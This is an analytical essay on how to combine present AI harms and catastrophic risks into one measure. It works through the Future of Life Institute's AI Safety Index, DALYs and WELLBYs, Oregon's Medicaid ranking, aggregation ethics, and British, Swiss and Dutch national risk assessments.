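The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* combines present harms and catastrophic risk into one score. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew about and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so Current Harms and Existential Safety each have a weight of one-sixth.

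The index grades companies on what they do, not on how much harm results. A grade for Existential Safety reflects a company's strategy, monitoring and research for controlling future AI systems, not the chance that the company will cause extinction. The experts apply the same standards to companies of every size, so a company with a billion users would get the same grade as one with a million for the same conduct, though the larger company could do far more damage. The index therefore can't show whether discrimination or catastrophe is the larger problem, but it shows how combining the two affects a score.

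Anthropic came first with an overall C+, despite a D+ for Existential Safety:

| Domain | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

These values give different overall scores under the three rules:

arithmetic mean = (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

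geometric mean = (2.3 × 2.7 × 2.7 × 1.3 × 3.0 × 3.3)^(1/6) ≈ 2.45

minimum = 1.3

The published score is 2.66, because the institute averages the unrounded domain grades. It seems to round down when it assigns letters, since it gave 2.66 a C+ (2.3) even though a B− (2.7) is much closer. Scores calculated from the letters therefore come out a little low.

Anthropic gets a C+ from either mean and a D+ from the minimum. Its lowest grade is in Existential Safety. Without that domain, its arithmetic mean would be 2.80, a B−, so including it lowers its overall grade by one step. That may be reasonable if the grade is meant to help someone choose the most responsible company overall. The D+ is more useful for judging whether any company could control a very powerful system, because it is the highest grade any company received in Existential Safety.

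The choice of mean would matter more if Anthropic's grades were further apart. Suppose Anthropic fell from D+ to D− on Existential Safety and rose from B− to B+ on Current Harms. The gain would offset the loss, so its arithmetic mean would stay at 2.55, but its geometric mean would fall to about 2.28, a C.

The geometric mean has a serious drawback here, though. An F counts as 0, so the six of the nine companies with at least one F would all score 0 overall on the letter values. The institute could separate them by adding 1 to every grade, but letter grades have no true zero, so the amount added would be arbitrary and could change the rankings.

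### Leaving out Current Harms

The total also depends on which domains the index includes. Z.ai, a Chinese company, finished fifth, and Elon Musk's xAI finished seventh. Without Current Harms, their order reverses on the letter values:

| Company | Published score | Mean of all six letters | Mean without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
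| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Z.ai has a C− for Current Harms and an F in three other domains. xAI has an F for Current Harms, where reviewers cited reports that its Grok chatbot produced large amounts of child sexual abuse material and helped people "nudify" others, including minors. Someone who thought an AI safety index should cover only catastrophe could remove Current Harms and rank xAI above both Chinese companies. Removing Existential Safety instead would not change the order of the nine companies, based on the values of their letter grades.

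The reversal is likely but not certain on the unrounded grades. The published scores imply that Z.ai's six domain grades add up to about 1.38 more than xAI's, so xAI overtakes Z.ai only if Z.ai leads by more than that on Current Harms. If the institute rounds letters down, a C− means a grade between 1.7 and 2.0 and an F means one below 0.7, so the lead could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.0.

Under Paruolo and colleagues' test, using the letter values and assuming straight-line relationships, Current Harms accounts for about 67% of the variation in the nine companies' overall scores. Every other domain accounts for at least 89%. Companies that publish good safety frameworks also tend to have better governance, share more information and do more about existential safety, so these domains rank them in much the same way. Current Harms is the domain most likely to rank them differently, and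 the others together can outweigh it. Nine companies are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that the overall score mainly reflects how well a company organises and documents its safety work.

Existential Safety has limited influence for another reason. Six companies got an F for it and the rest scored between D and D+, so it does little to separate them. It contributes only about 11% of the spread in overall scores, although it has one-sixth of the weight. People who care mainly about present harms and people who care mainly about extinction could both complain that their domain has less than an equal influence despite the equal weights.

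Critics of extinction talk have another reason to worry about the Current Harms domain, which the institute admits "likely understates the true scope of harm". The domain relies on safety benchmarks, tests of safeguards and documented incidents. The institute lists harms that are difficult to count or to attribute to one company, including self-harm, wrongful deaths, effects on education and environmental costs. Reviewers did consider some alleged deaths, such as the suicides that led to lawsuits against OpenAI, but only as part of the record of incidents.

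Reweighting cannot correct this. Doubling the weight of Current Harms would double the influence of the benchmarks and incidents the institute already has, but the harms it can't measure would still count for little or nothing. This understatement is also a reason not to treat a C for Current Harms and a C for Risk Assessment as equally good, although averaging the grades does.

### Attention and visible components

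Supporters of indices reply that a crude total can be worth publishing because people notice it. In *The HDI 2010*, written for the UNDP, Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011) attribute the popularity of the Human Development Index (HDI) partly to its simplicity. The economist Amartya Sen at first criticized combining such indicators, but later called the HDI a success because of the attention and debate it attracted. A table with separate figures for health, schooling and income might have been more accurate, but it would probably not have competed with national income for news coverage.

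The Future of Life Institute likewise hopes that making companies' safety practices visible and comparable will put reputational pressure on them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, claims in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that its survey of companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He adds that more than half of the companies took part, compared with little or no interest at first. This is encouraging, but Tegmark is not a neutral judge of the index's success. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond to the survey, and the institute itself found that four leading companies have weakened their earlier promises to pause development.

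The other defence is that a total doesn't have to replace its parts. The OECD recommends breaking an index back down into its components, and its handbook does this with an index of countries' technology. Finland scored 74 overall but only 19 for patents. Japan scored 70 overall, with 100 for patents and 21 for internet use. The separate scores show almost opposite strengths in two countries that would look very similar from their totals alone.

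News coverage of the AI Safety Index supports this defence up to a point, because Anthropic's good overall grade did not hide its poor grade on existential safety. Axios reported Anthropic's C+ and also that existential safety was the industry's weakest category. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported both Anthropic's top ranking and the industry's failure to deal with existential threats.

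But journalists don't give every component equal attention. The headline of Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, called the previous edition "an existential safety index". Axios discussed companies' military work but did not mention the grades for Current Harms. Critics who fear that concern about extinction will overshadow present harms could reasonably worry about this coverage, but the single number didn't cause it, since editors would be just as free to pick the most alarming grade from a dashboard of separate ones.

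Publishing the components also lets outsiders dispute the result. Mistral, the French company that finished last, told Axios that the approach penalises models whose weights anyone can download, because the businesses that use them can add their own safeguards. Axios also noted that several of the reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI. A reader who shares either objection can discount the relevant grades and recalculate the total, but only roughly, because the institute publishes the domain grades as letters and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Publishing the unrounded domain grades would show whether xAI overtakes Z.ai when Current Harms is left out.

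## What health and welfare measures show about adding up harms

The AI Safety Index's total has no meaning outside the index, because nobody can say what a grade point is worth. Since the early 1990s, health researchers have added up different kinds of harm in a unit that does mean something, a year of healthy life. Some governments have tried to set budgets in much the same way.

### Years lost to death and disability

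The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) stands for one lost year of healthy life. Researchers introduced it for the Global Burden of Disease, a study that estimates how much harm diseases and injuries do around the world. The total has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0, equivalent to full health, to 1, equivalent to death.

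Suppose a hospital's AI system miscalculates doses of an antibiotic that can damage hearing. One patient dies who would otherwise have lived 45 more years. Ten others lose all their hearing and live for another 40 years each. The 2013 edition of the study gives complete hearing loss a weight of 0.215:

death: 45 years

hearing loss: 10 × 40 × 0.215 = 86 years

total: 45 + 86 = 131 DALYs

In the Delphi study's severity table, the death alone would set this accident's level, even though the ten patients' deafness accounts for about two-thirds of the harm in DALYs. The DALY also has a true zero, so it can be multiplied by a probability to give an expected harm. For a 10% chance of the same accident, that is 13.1 DALYs.

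The answer depends heavily on the weight, though. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* lists three very different weights for complete hearing loss:

| Source of the weight | Weight | Harm from deafness | Total with the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global study, 2010 edition | 0.033 | 13 | 58 |
| Global study, 2013 edition | 0.215 | 86 | 131 |
| South Korean survey | 0.669 | 268 | 313 |

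The death is more than three times as bad as all ten cases of deafness together with the 2010 weight, but about a sixth as bad with the Korean weight.

### How the public set the weights

In the 1990s, a panel of ten health experts produced the first large set of weights by evaluating 483 health states. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that critics objected to the small size of the panel, and that later editions used answers from more than 60,000 members of the public.

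Most people would struggle to say whether deafness is 3% or 20% as bad as death, so the later surveys described two imaginary people with different conditions and asked which one was healthier. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* explains that the researchers surveyed adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania, Hungary, Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States, and that anyone could answer an internet version. The researchers used the answers to produce weights for 235 health states.

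Each answer only ranks two conditions, so the statistical model uses the level of disagreement between respondents to estimate how far apart the conditions are. If 95% of respondents think that a person with asthma is healthier than a person with advanced cancer, the model places the two conditions far apart. If respondents split almost evenly, it places them close together. This assumes that wide agreement indicates a large difference, which is not always true. Nearly everyone would agree that losing two fingers is worse than losing one, even if the difference is small. Similarly, if a panel used the method for AI harms, nearly everyone would agree that 2,000 wrongful detentions are worse than 1,990.

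The comparisons also don't show where death belongs on the scale. To find out, the researchers asked some respondents to choose between health programmes, such as one that prevents 1,000 deaths and one that prevents 5,000 cases of a lasting illness. If people were evenly divided, each case would be about a fifth as bad as a death. An AI panel would most want to know this ratio, but it is the least reliable part of the method. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* describes a Dutch survey that took its link between illness and death from the global study, because earlier web surveys had produced low-quality answers to such questions.

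Survey results agreed across countries more closely than one might expect. In the first round, each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* describes a second round, which covered Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability* found no systematic differences by education or income either.

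But a correlation shows only that the relative spacing between conditions is similar across countries. If every Korean weight were three times the global one, the correlation would be perfect, but the two sets of weights would still imply different numbers of cases of deafness as bad as one death. In *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) add that people in different cultures may judge pain differently, and they consider the debate over universal weights unsettled.

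*Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* points out that small errors in the weights matter most for mild conditions that affect many people. The weight for mild hearing loss is 0.005 in the 2010 edition and 0.010 in the 2013 edition, so 1 million people with the condition for one year would count as 5,000 DALYs under the first and 10,000 under the second. Many present harms from AI also have a slight effect on each of a very large number of people.

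### Anand and Hanson's objections

The original DALY contained two further value judgements. It gave more weight to years lived in early adulthood, and Giving What We Can, which promotes effective charity, notes that the weight peaked at around age 25. It also discounted future years by 3% a year, which would reduce the hospital patient's 45 lost years to about 25.

Supporters of age weights argued that young adults have social roles on which children and old people depend. In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997), the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson found the implications of both age weights and discounting unacceptable. The Global Burden of Disease dropped both in its 2010 edition, which made the death of a child count for much more than before, even though disease itself had not changed. Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of the DALY*, review how these choices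 and the assumed life expectancy have changed.

The revision did not remove another of Anand and Hanson's objections. They argued that measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources are separate exercises that need different information, and that allocating resources simply by minimising total DALYs would be unfair.

Minimising DALYs could lead to unfair decisions. Suppose a hospital can save either a deaf patient or a hearing patient, and each would live another 40 years. Saving the hearing patient averts 40 DALYs. Saving the deaf patient averts only 31.4, because the survivor's deafness adds 8.6 back to the total. A doctor who minimised DALYs would let the deaf patient die. The disability weight may be a fair estimate of how much hearing is worth to someone, but it does not justify refusing to save a life.

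### Oregon's list

In 1989 the American state of Oregon tried to let one number decide what to fund. It wanted its Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments. The legislature created a commission to rank treatments in order of importance and, according to a history of the list by Coffman, the commission first tried a formula:

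priority score = cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years it lasts)

A lower score meant a higher priority. Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process* that, under standard theory, funding treatments in this order produces the most health from a fixed budget. Tengs and Graham applied the same reasoning to life-saving measures.

The first list came out in 1990 and embarrassed the commission. It put treatment for thumb-sucking and acute headaches well above treatment for cystic fibrosis, according to The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991). Capping a tooth came 371st, one place above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman if doctors leave it untreated. The commission's estimates for these two were roughly as follows:

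tooth: $38 ÷ (0.08 × 4 years) ≈ $119

surgery: $4,015 ÷ (0.71 × 48 years) ≈ $118

The unrounded figures put the tooth slightly ahead. The formula credited the surgery, which would save a woman's life, with about 106 times as much benefit as capping one tooth. But the surgery also cost about 105 times as much, so the same money would cap about 105 teeth. The ranking therefore makes sense only if benefits that small can add up to the benefit of saving a life. Hadorn argued at the time that cost-effectiveness had conflicted with the "rule of rescue", people's sense of a duty to save anyone whose life is in danger.

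The problems with Oregon's 1990 list may owe as much to bad data as to bad ethics. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the list with published studies of what treatments cost and achieve. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.08, so the list bore almost no relation to cost-effectiveness as measured in those studies. Oregon is therefore weaker evidence against adding up benefits than people often assume. It better illustrates how a precise formula can produce nonsense when hundreds of its inputs are guesses.

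The commission then changed its method. It ranked broad categories, such as maternity care and comfort care for the dying, using public consultation and its own judgement. Within each category it ranked treatments by their effect on health and how well they worked, and used cost only to break ties. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 entries and that the state could pay for the first 587. The legislature could move that cutoff but not reorder the list. Despite the smaller role of cost, this list matched published cost-effectiveness studies better than the first one had, with a correlation of 0.39.

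In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan because it thought the ranking relied partly on the view that life with a disability is worth less, which would violate disability law. Oregon removed those judgements and won approval the following year. An AI regulator could copy the two-stage method. It could first decide, for example, that lethal failures come before those that cause inconvenience, and then rank the failures within each group, which would produce an order of priority but no total.

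### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Oregon's commissioners disliked what their sum implied, but they did not show that adding was a mistake. The best-known argument that it is correct comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It has three assumptions:

1. What is better or worse for each person follows expected utility theory. This means that one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
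2. What is better or worse overall follows the same theory.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

According to the theorem, the overall value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's utilities if we choose a suitable scale for each person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof that uses gifts of fruit, and a version with harms shows the main idea. Suppose a faulty system might wrongly detain Ann and might wrongly stop Bob's benefits. Under the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether both of them suffer or neither does. Under the second, heads means that only Ann suffers and tails means that only Bob does. Ann has a 50% chance of detention either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of losing his benefits either way.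 Neither person has any reason to prefer one gamble, so by the third assumption they are equally bad overall. If H is overall harm, the second assumption gives:

½ × H(both) + ½ × H(neither) = ½ × H(Ann only) + ½ × H(Bob only)

Since H(neither) is zero, H(both) = H(Ann only) + H(Bob only). When only Ann is affected, the third assumption makes the overall ranking follow what is better or worse for her, so H(Ann only) reflects her own utility.

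The same reasoning supports counting expected deaths. Each of 1,000 people faces the same risk whether there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they all die or a certainty that one of them, picked at random, dies. For Harsanyi, the two cases are therefore equally bad.

People who care about equality can resist this, because the second gamble is sure to leave either Ann or Bob worse off than the other, while the first gives them the same fate. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the third assumption. The theorem also covers only a fixed population, so it doesn't show how to count the generations who would never exist after an extinction. Expected utility theory assumes that any two prospects can be ranked, which Raz and Chang deny.

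### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi wanted his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, but it may not do so even if all three assumptions hold. The utilities in the theorem describe how gambles compare, and Amartya Sen objected that they need not measure how much wellbeing anyone has. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote Sen's verdict that one of Harsanyi's results is "primarily a representation theorem".

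Suppose utility is the square root of wellbeing, and compare two ways for Ann and Bob to share ten units of wellbeing:

| | Total wellbeing | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Five units each | 10 | √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5 |
| Ten for Ann, none for Bob | 10 | √10 + √0 ≈ 3.2 |

A utilitarian thinks an equal and an unequal split of the same total wellbeing are equally good. Prioritarianism favours the equal split, because it counts a gain for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. It satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions just as well as utilitarianism does. John Weymark later made Sen's objection formal. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that two critics had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it rescues Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism.

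Greaves replies that the objection assumes an exact amount of wellbeing exists apart from the utilities, which may not be true. If someone claims that one box is twice the size of another, they could mean twice the height or twice the volume, and until they choose, there is no fact about whether they are right. Greaves thinks "wellbeing" was similarly unclear before Harsanyi wrote, so Harsanyi was free to define it exactly using people's attitudes to risk.

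This dispute has limited bearing on an AI panel, because on either reading the panel may add something up, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the exchange rate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the theorem neither assumes nor implies that one person's good can be compared with another's. The panel would still have to decide how much Ann's detention counts relative to Bob's lost benefits.

### Scanlon's transmitter room

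The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a famous example against adding up small harms. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they must free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

If annoyance adds up, then with enough viewers, Jones should be left to suffer until the match ends. The philosopher Hart points out that an unrestricted sum has the same kind of implication even if the small harms are fleeting itches. Scanlon instead compares people one at a time. On his view, no single viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's, and the viewers cannot combine their complaints.

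AI products can easily produce such cases. Suppose a chatbot outage frustrates 200 million users for ten minutes, and each minute of frustration is a tenth as bad as losing a minute of life. The total harm is equivalent to losing about 380 years of life. If five people die in a driverless car and each loses 40 years of life, the total is 200 years. If harms are added without restriction, engineers who can prevent only one of the two should prevent the outage and let the five people die.

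Refusing to add up harms at all is no more appealing. A regulator that always put the largest individual harm first would have to prevent one death rather than a million cases of paralysis.

### Voorhoeve's limited aggregation

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to find a position between these two. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, which Patrick Tomlin sets out clause by clause in *On Limited Aggregation*, explains both judgements roughly as follows:

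1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
5. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

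To decide what is strong enough, Voorhoeve asks roughly whether a person could reasonably choose to avoid the smaller harm themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Someone could reasonably refuse to be paralysed to save a stranger's life, but could not reasonably refuse to go without a chatbot for ten minutes. By this test, the frustration of the 200 million users does not count against the five deaths, so the engineers should prevent the deaths.

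The principle is less welcome to people who worry about bias. Most of us would think badly of someone who let a stranger die to avoid being refused a loan. If that judgement is right, then under the principle a wrongly refused loan is never relevant to a death, and a lender could discriminate against ten million people without doing as much harm as a single fatal crash. A campaigner could answer that discrimination also wrongs people in ways other than reducing their wellbeing, but Voorhoeve's claims are about wellbeing.

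It is also unclear how to apply the principle to risk. A grant that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million makes each living person very slightly safer. That gain looks too small to weigh against one person's certain death if claims are judged by each person's prospects beforehand, but 8.2 billion people have a claim to stay alive if claims are judged by what would happen in the catastrophe. People accept very small risks of death for minor conveniences, such as when they drive to a cinema, and the value of a statistical life depends on such trade-offs. It is hard to see how a rule that never let convenience outweigh a death could permit them.

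### Horton's dilemma

The best-known objection to limited aggregation comes from the philosopher Joe Horton. Suppose that a lost hand is relevant to a death and a broken finger is relevant to a lost hand, but a broken finger is not relevant to a death. A factory can fix one of two faults in its robots. Fault A will cause one worker to lose a hand, and fault B will break a finger of each of a million workers. The broken fingers are relevant to the lost hand and there are a million of them, so the factory should fix B.

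Engineers then discover that A will also kill someone with 39 years left to live, while B will kill someone with 40 years left and break ten more fingers. This adds more harm to B than to A. But because A now involves a death, B's broken fingers no longer count in the comparison. The comparison is now between a death and a lost hand from A and a slightly worse death from B, so the factory should switch to fixing A.

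One could avoid this result by letting the two deaths cancel out, so that the fingers again compete only with the hand. But that leads to another problem:

| Choice | First option prevents | Second option prevents | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | One death | A million broken fingers | First |
| Tuesday | 1,000 lost hands | One death | First |
| Both days together | One death and 1,000 lost hands | One death and a million broken fingers | Second, if 1,000 broken fingers are worse than a lost hand |

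The first option wins when the factory decides each day separately but can lose when it makes both decisions at once. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that neither result is fatal to the view.

Hart may be right about the ethics, but a public agency would find either result awkward. A department that approves safety projects one by one could reach a different answer from one that approves them as an annual package. Limited aggregation also rules out a fixed score for each harm, because a broken finger counts when weighed against a lost hand but not against a death. Someone who accepts limited aggregation can still compare any two options, but can't give officials a table of points to add up.

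### Harms that are not health losses

The DALY works well for some of the harms AI causes. It covers deaths and injuries in car crashes, and it can include distress that amounts to a condition such as depression or anxiety. It could also cover the illness that followed when Arkansas's software cut disabled people's hours of care.

The health measure does not capture the harm of most wrongful decisions, because its surveys ask which of two people is healthier. A woman whose bank wrongly refuses her a loan because of her ethnicity may be exactly as healthy as a woman whose bank approves one. A man whose government uses AI to make his vote meaningless may also be just as healthy as a man whose vote counts. Both harms score zero unless the person becomes ill.

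A broader unit might cover them. British officials use the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which is a one-point change for one year in one person's life satisfaction, as they rate it from 0 to 10. What Works Wellbeing (2020) describes the reasoning as classically utilitarian, because every person counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. One estimate behind this figure starts from the price that the government puts on a year in full health, about £70,000. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is as bad as death, so a healthy year is worth 7 points:

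£70,158 ÷ 7 ≈ £10,000 per WELLBY

The other estimate, about £16,000, is the extra income that would raise life satisfaction by one point. The Treasury took the midpoint of the two estimates.

The Delphi study's severity table equated a software engineer's year of unemployment with a death, which is badly wrong by the WELLBY's exchange rates. The Treasury cites evidence that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, apart from the effect of lost pay. A death that takes away 40 healthy years, at 7 points a year, loses 280 points, as much as about 609 years of unemployment. This figure is uncertain because it treats a life satisfaction score of 1 as being as bad as death. A small British study put that score at about 2, which would lower the figure to about 522 years. The Treasury also discounts future wellbeing, starting at 1.5% a year, which would lower it further. Any of these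 ratios is far more believable than the table's one to one.

The WELLBY can also measure harms that had no column in the severity table. The Treasury cites a difference of 0.7 points between moderate and mild loneliness. If chatbots moved 10,000 people from mild to moderate loneliness for a year, the loss would be 7,000 WELLBYs, or £91 million, even if nobody died or lost money. Proving that the chatbots caused the loneliness would be the hard part.

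### What life satisfaction misses

The arithmetic works only if a rise in life satisfaction from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and a point means the same to everybody. The Treasury acknowledges that wellbeing studies typically assume this. If people's answers rank levels of satisfaction but don't show the distances between them, averaging the answers has the same weakness as averaging severity levels.

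Even if everyone used the scale identically, it would still be hard to measure discrimination with it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people because of their ethnicity, and each loses 0.1 points of life satisfaction for a year. The loss is 100 WELLBYs, or £1.3 million. The loss would be the same if the lender had refused them for a good reason and they were just as disappointed. If the lender lent the money to 1,000 other people instead, and each gained 0.1 points for a year, the net loss would be zero. A victim who never learns why the lender refused may also report no humiliation.

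The WELLBY counts discrimination only through its effect on how satisfied people are. That effect is worth counting, but Mantelero would say that the law forbids discrimination whether or not it makes anyone less satisfied. Harsanyi's third assumption has the same limit, because it excludes any wrong that leaves nobody worse off. The Treasury lists the ability to influence decisions among the things that matter for wellbeing, but its table of effects has no figure for political voice or discrimination.

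Life satisfaction surveys are no help with catastrophic risk either. The Treasury warns that they are unlikely to register small changes in probability, such as those from slightly safer roads. They measure changes that have already happened to someone, so they could not detect a fall in the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%. A panel could multiply the probability by the years of life at stake and convert the result into WELLBYs, but this would only restate the expected deaths in a different unit.

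The British government does not treat the WELLBY as a single scale for policy. Its *Green Book* (2026), a general guide to assessing public spending, tells officials to put a money value on costs and benefits where they can. But it also says that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money, and that officials must consider effects they could not price and who gains or loses. Its values for life and health are not meant for rescues like Jones's. Officials may use the summary figures only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, such as two plans for auditing hiring software. They could not use them to choose between those audits and a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe.

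## Ways to compare AI risks without a single number

Governments compare dangers as different as floods and terrorist attacks. Britain and the Netherlands have led this work since 2007, and more than 100 of their provinces and counties had regional assessments by 2013, as Vlek noted in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (2013). People who take a middle position on AI harms think regulators can similarly rank many risks well enough to act on, without calculating how much of one harm equals another for every pair.

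### Three national risk assessments

The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* in July 2026, along with *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, which explains the method. For each risk, officials describe the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They put its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and score its impact from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment, and depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The MIT-led survey of AI risks used a similar rule.

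Officials estimate the likelihood of attacks over two years and of other risks over five. An attack with a 4% chance over two years goes in the 1% to 5% band. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which is in the next band up. If officials plotted AI risks this way, misuse would look less likely than accidents that happen equally often.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection converts different kinds of damage into money and adds them up. Its *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) lists 12 kinds, which experts estimate for one scenario per hazard. A death counts as CHF 7.4 million, a life-threatening injury as CHF 500,000, a day without drinking water as CHF 500 per person, and a day without electricity as CHF 50 per person.

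Four kinds of damage, including lost confidence in the government, have no natural unit. For these, experts choose from a list of descriptions, each with its own price. Suppose an AI system that balances a power grid fails. A million people lose electricity for two days, 20 people die, and weeks of harsh press coverage and scattered demonstrations follow. Leaving aside repairs and lost output, the damage is:

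deaths: 20 × CHF 7.4 million = CHF 148 million

electricity: 1 million people × 2 days × CHF 50 = CHF 100 million

lost confidence: CHF 270 million

total: CHF 518 million

More than half of the total depends on how significant the experts think the issues raised by the failure were. Lost confidence costs CHF 270 million if they rate the issues "significant", but CHF 87 million if they rate them of "medium significance". The difference of CHF 183 million is more than the amount assigned to all 20 deaths.

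The Swiss office admits that the weights for different goods and services have no scientific basis and that its prices can have a crucial effect on the total. It also warns that multiplying damage by likelihood hides whether a risk is rare and severe or common and mild.

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), a group of research institutes and intelligence services, produces the Dutch assessment. Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010), in *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*, describe the original approach as multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option separately on several criteria before comparing or combining the scores. For ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022), experts rated more than 60 scenarios from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) on each of 18 criteria, including deaths and damage to democratic institutions. The Dutch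 government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) keeps this assessment as part of the framework for national security.

ANV calculates an overall impact class from these ratings. In one scenario, an attack on a cloud provider did the maximum harm to digital infrastructure and barely any other harm. Its overall class was "very serious", one below the top. Using only the worst rating would have made it catastrophic, while a plain average over 18 criteria would have made it minor.

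| | Britain | Switzerland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of damage | 7 dimensions | 12 indicators | 18 criteria |
| How they combine | The most severe consequences drive the score | Converted into francs and added | One overall class calculated from the ratings |
| Deliberate attacks | Likelihood over two years instead of five | Separate chart, by plausibility | Same chart as other risks |

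Some of the Dutch ratings contain moral judgements. ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a guide to the scoring, raises the rating of a computer system breach by one class if the attacker had an ideological or geopolitical motive, so the same breach counts as worse when a hostile state is behind it. Because the rule is written down, people who doubt that intent makes a harm worse can find it and object to it.

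The method can also overlook small populations. ANV concedes that a disaster that sends a few dozen people to hospital would not count as major, although it could overwhelm a small Caribbean island. It wrote a separate assessment for the Dutch Caribbean islands. A regulator could likewise assess the effects of biased software on an ethnic minority separately, so that a national total does not hide harm to the group.

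The Swiss and Dutch tables avoid one fault of the Delphi study's severity table, in which the implied price of a death varied a hundredfold. Dutch thresholds for deaths and costs both rise tenfold with each class, so the implied price is always €5 million per death. In the Swiss table, 10 deaths, 100 life-threatening injuries and 100,000 person-days without water all mark the top of the lowest class, because each comes to CHF 50 million. (For this purpose a death counts as CHF 5 million. The office adds the other CHF 2.4 million, for lost work and spending, to the final total.)

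### Where AI fits

None of the three assessments ranks AI as a risk of its own. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) describes 44 hazards, none of them AI. The British government calls AI a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks by a different method, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. Jarvis (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the government also has a separate register of AI risks, which includes loss of control.

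British officials still have to show how AI worsens the sudden emergencies in the main register. If AI makes cyberattacks more likely, they can move the entry for cyberattacks up without giving AI its own entry. This is a good way to avoid counting the same attack twice. But the label "chronic" suits only some AI risks. It fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe much better than the sudden, decisive kind.

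Discrimination also fits badly, because none of the 12 Swiss indicators covers it. Software that wrongly stopped an ethnic minority's benefits would count mainly through the poverty, illness or lost confidence in the government that it caused. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition of the register, mentions a group of reviewers who looked at disproportionate effects on vulnerable people. Such reviewers can correct scores only for scenarios already in the register.

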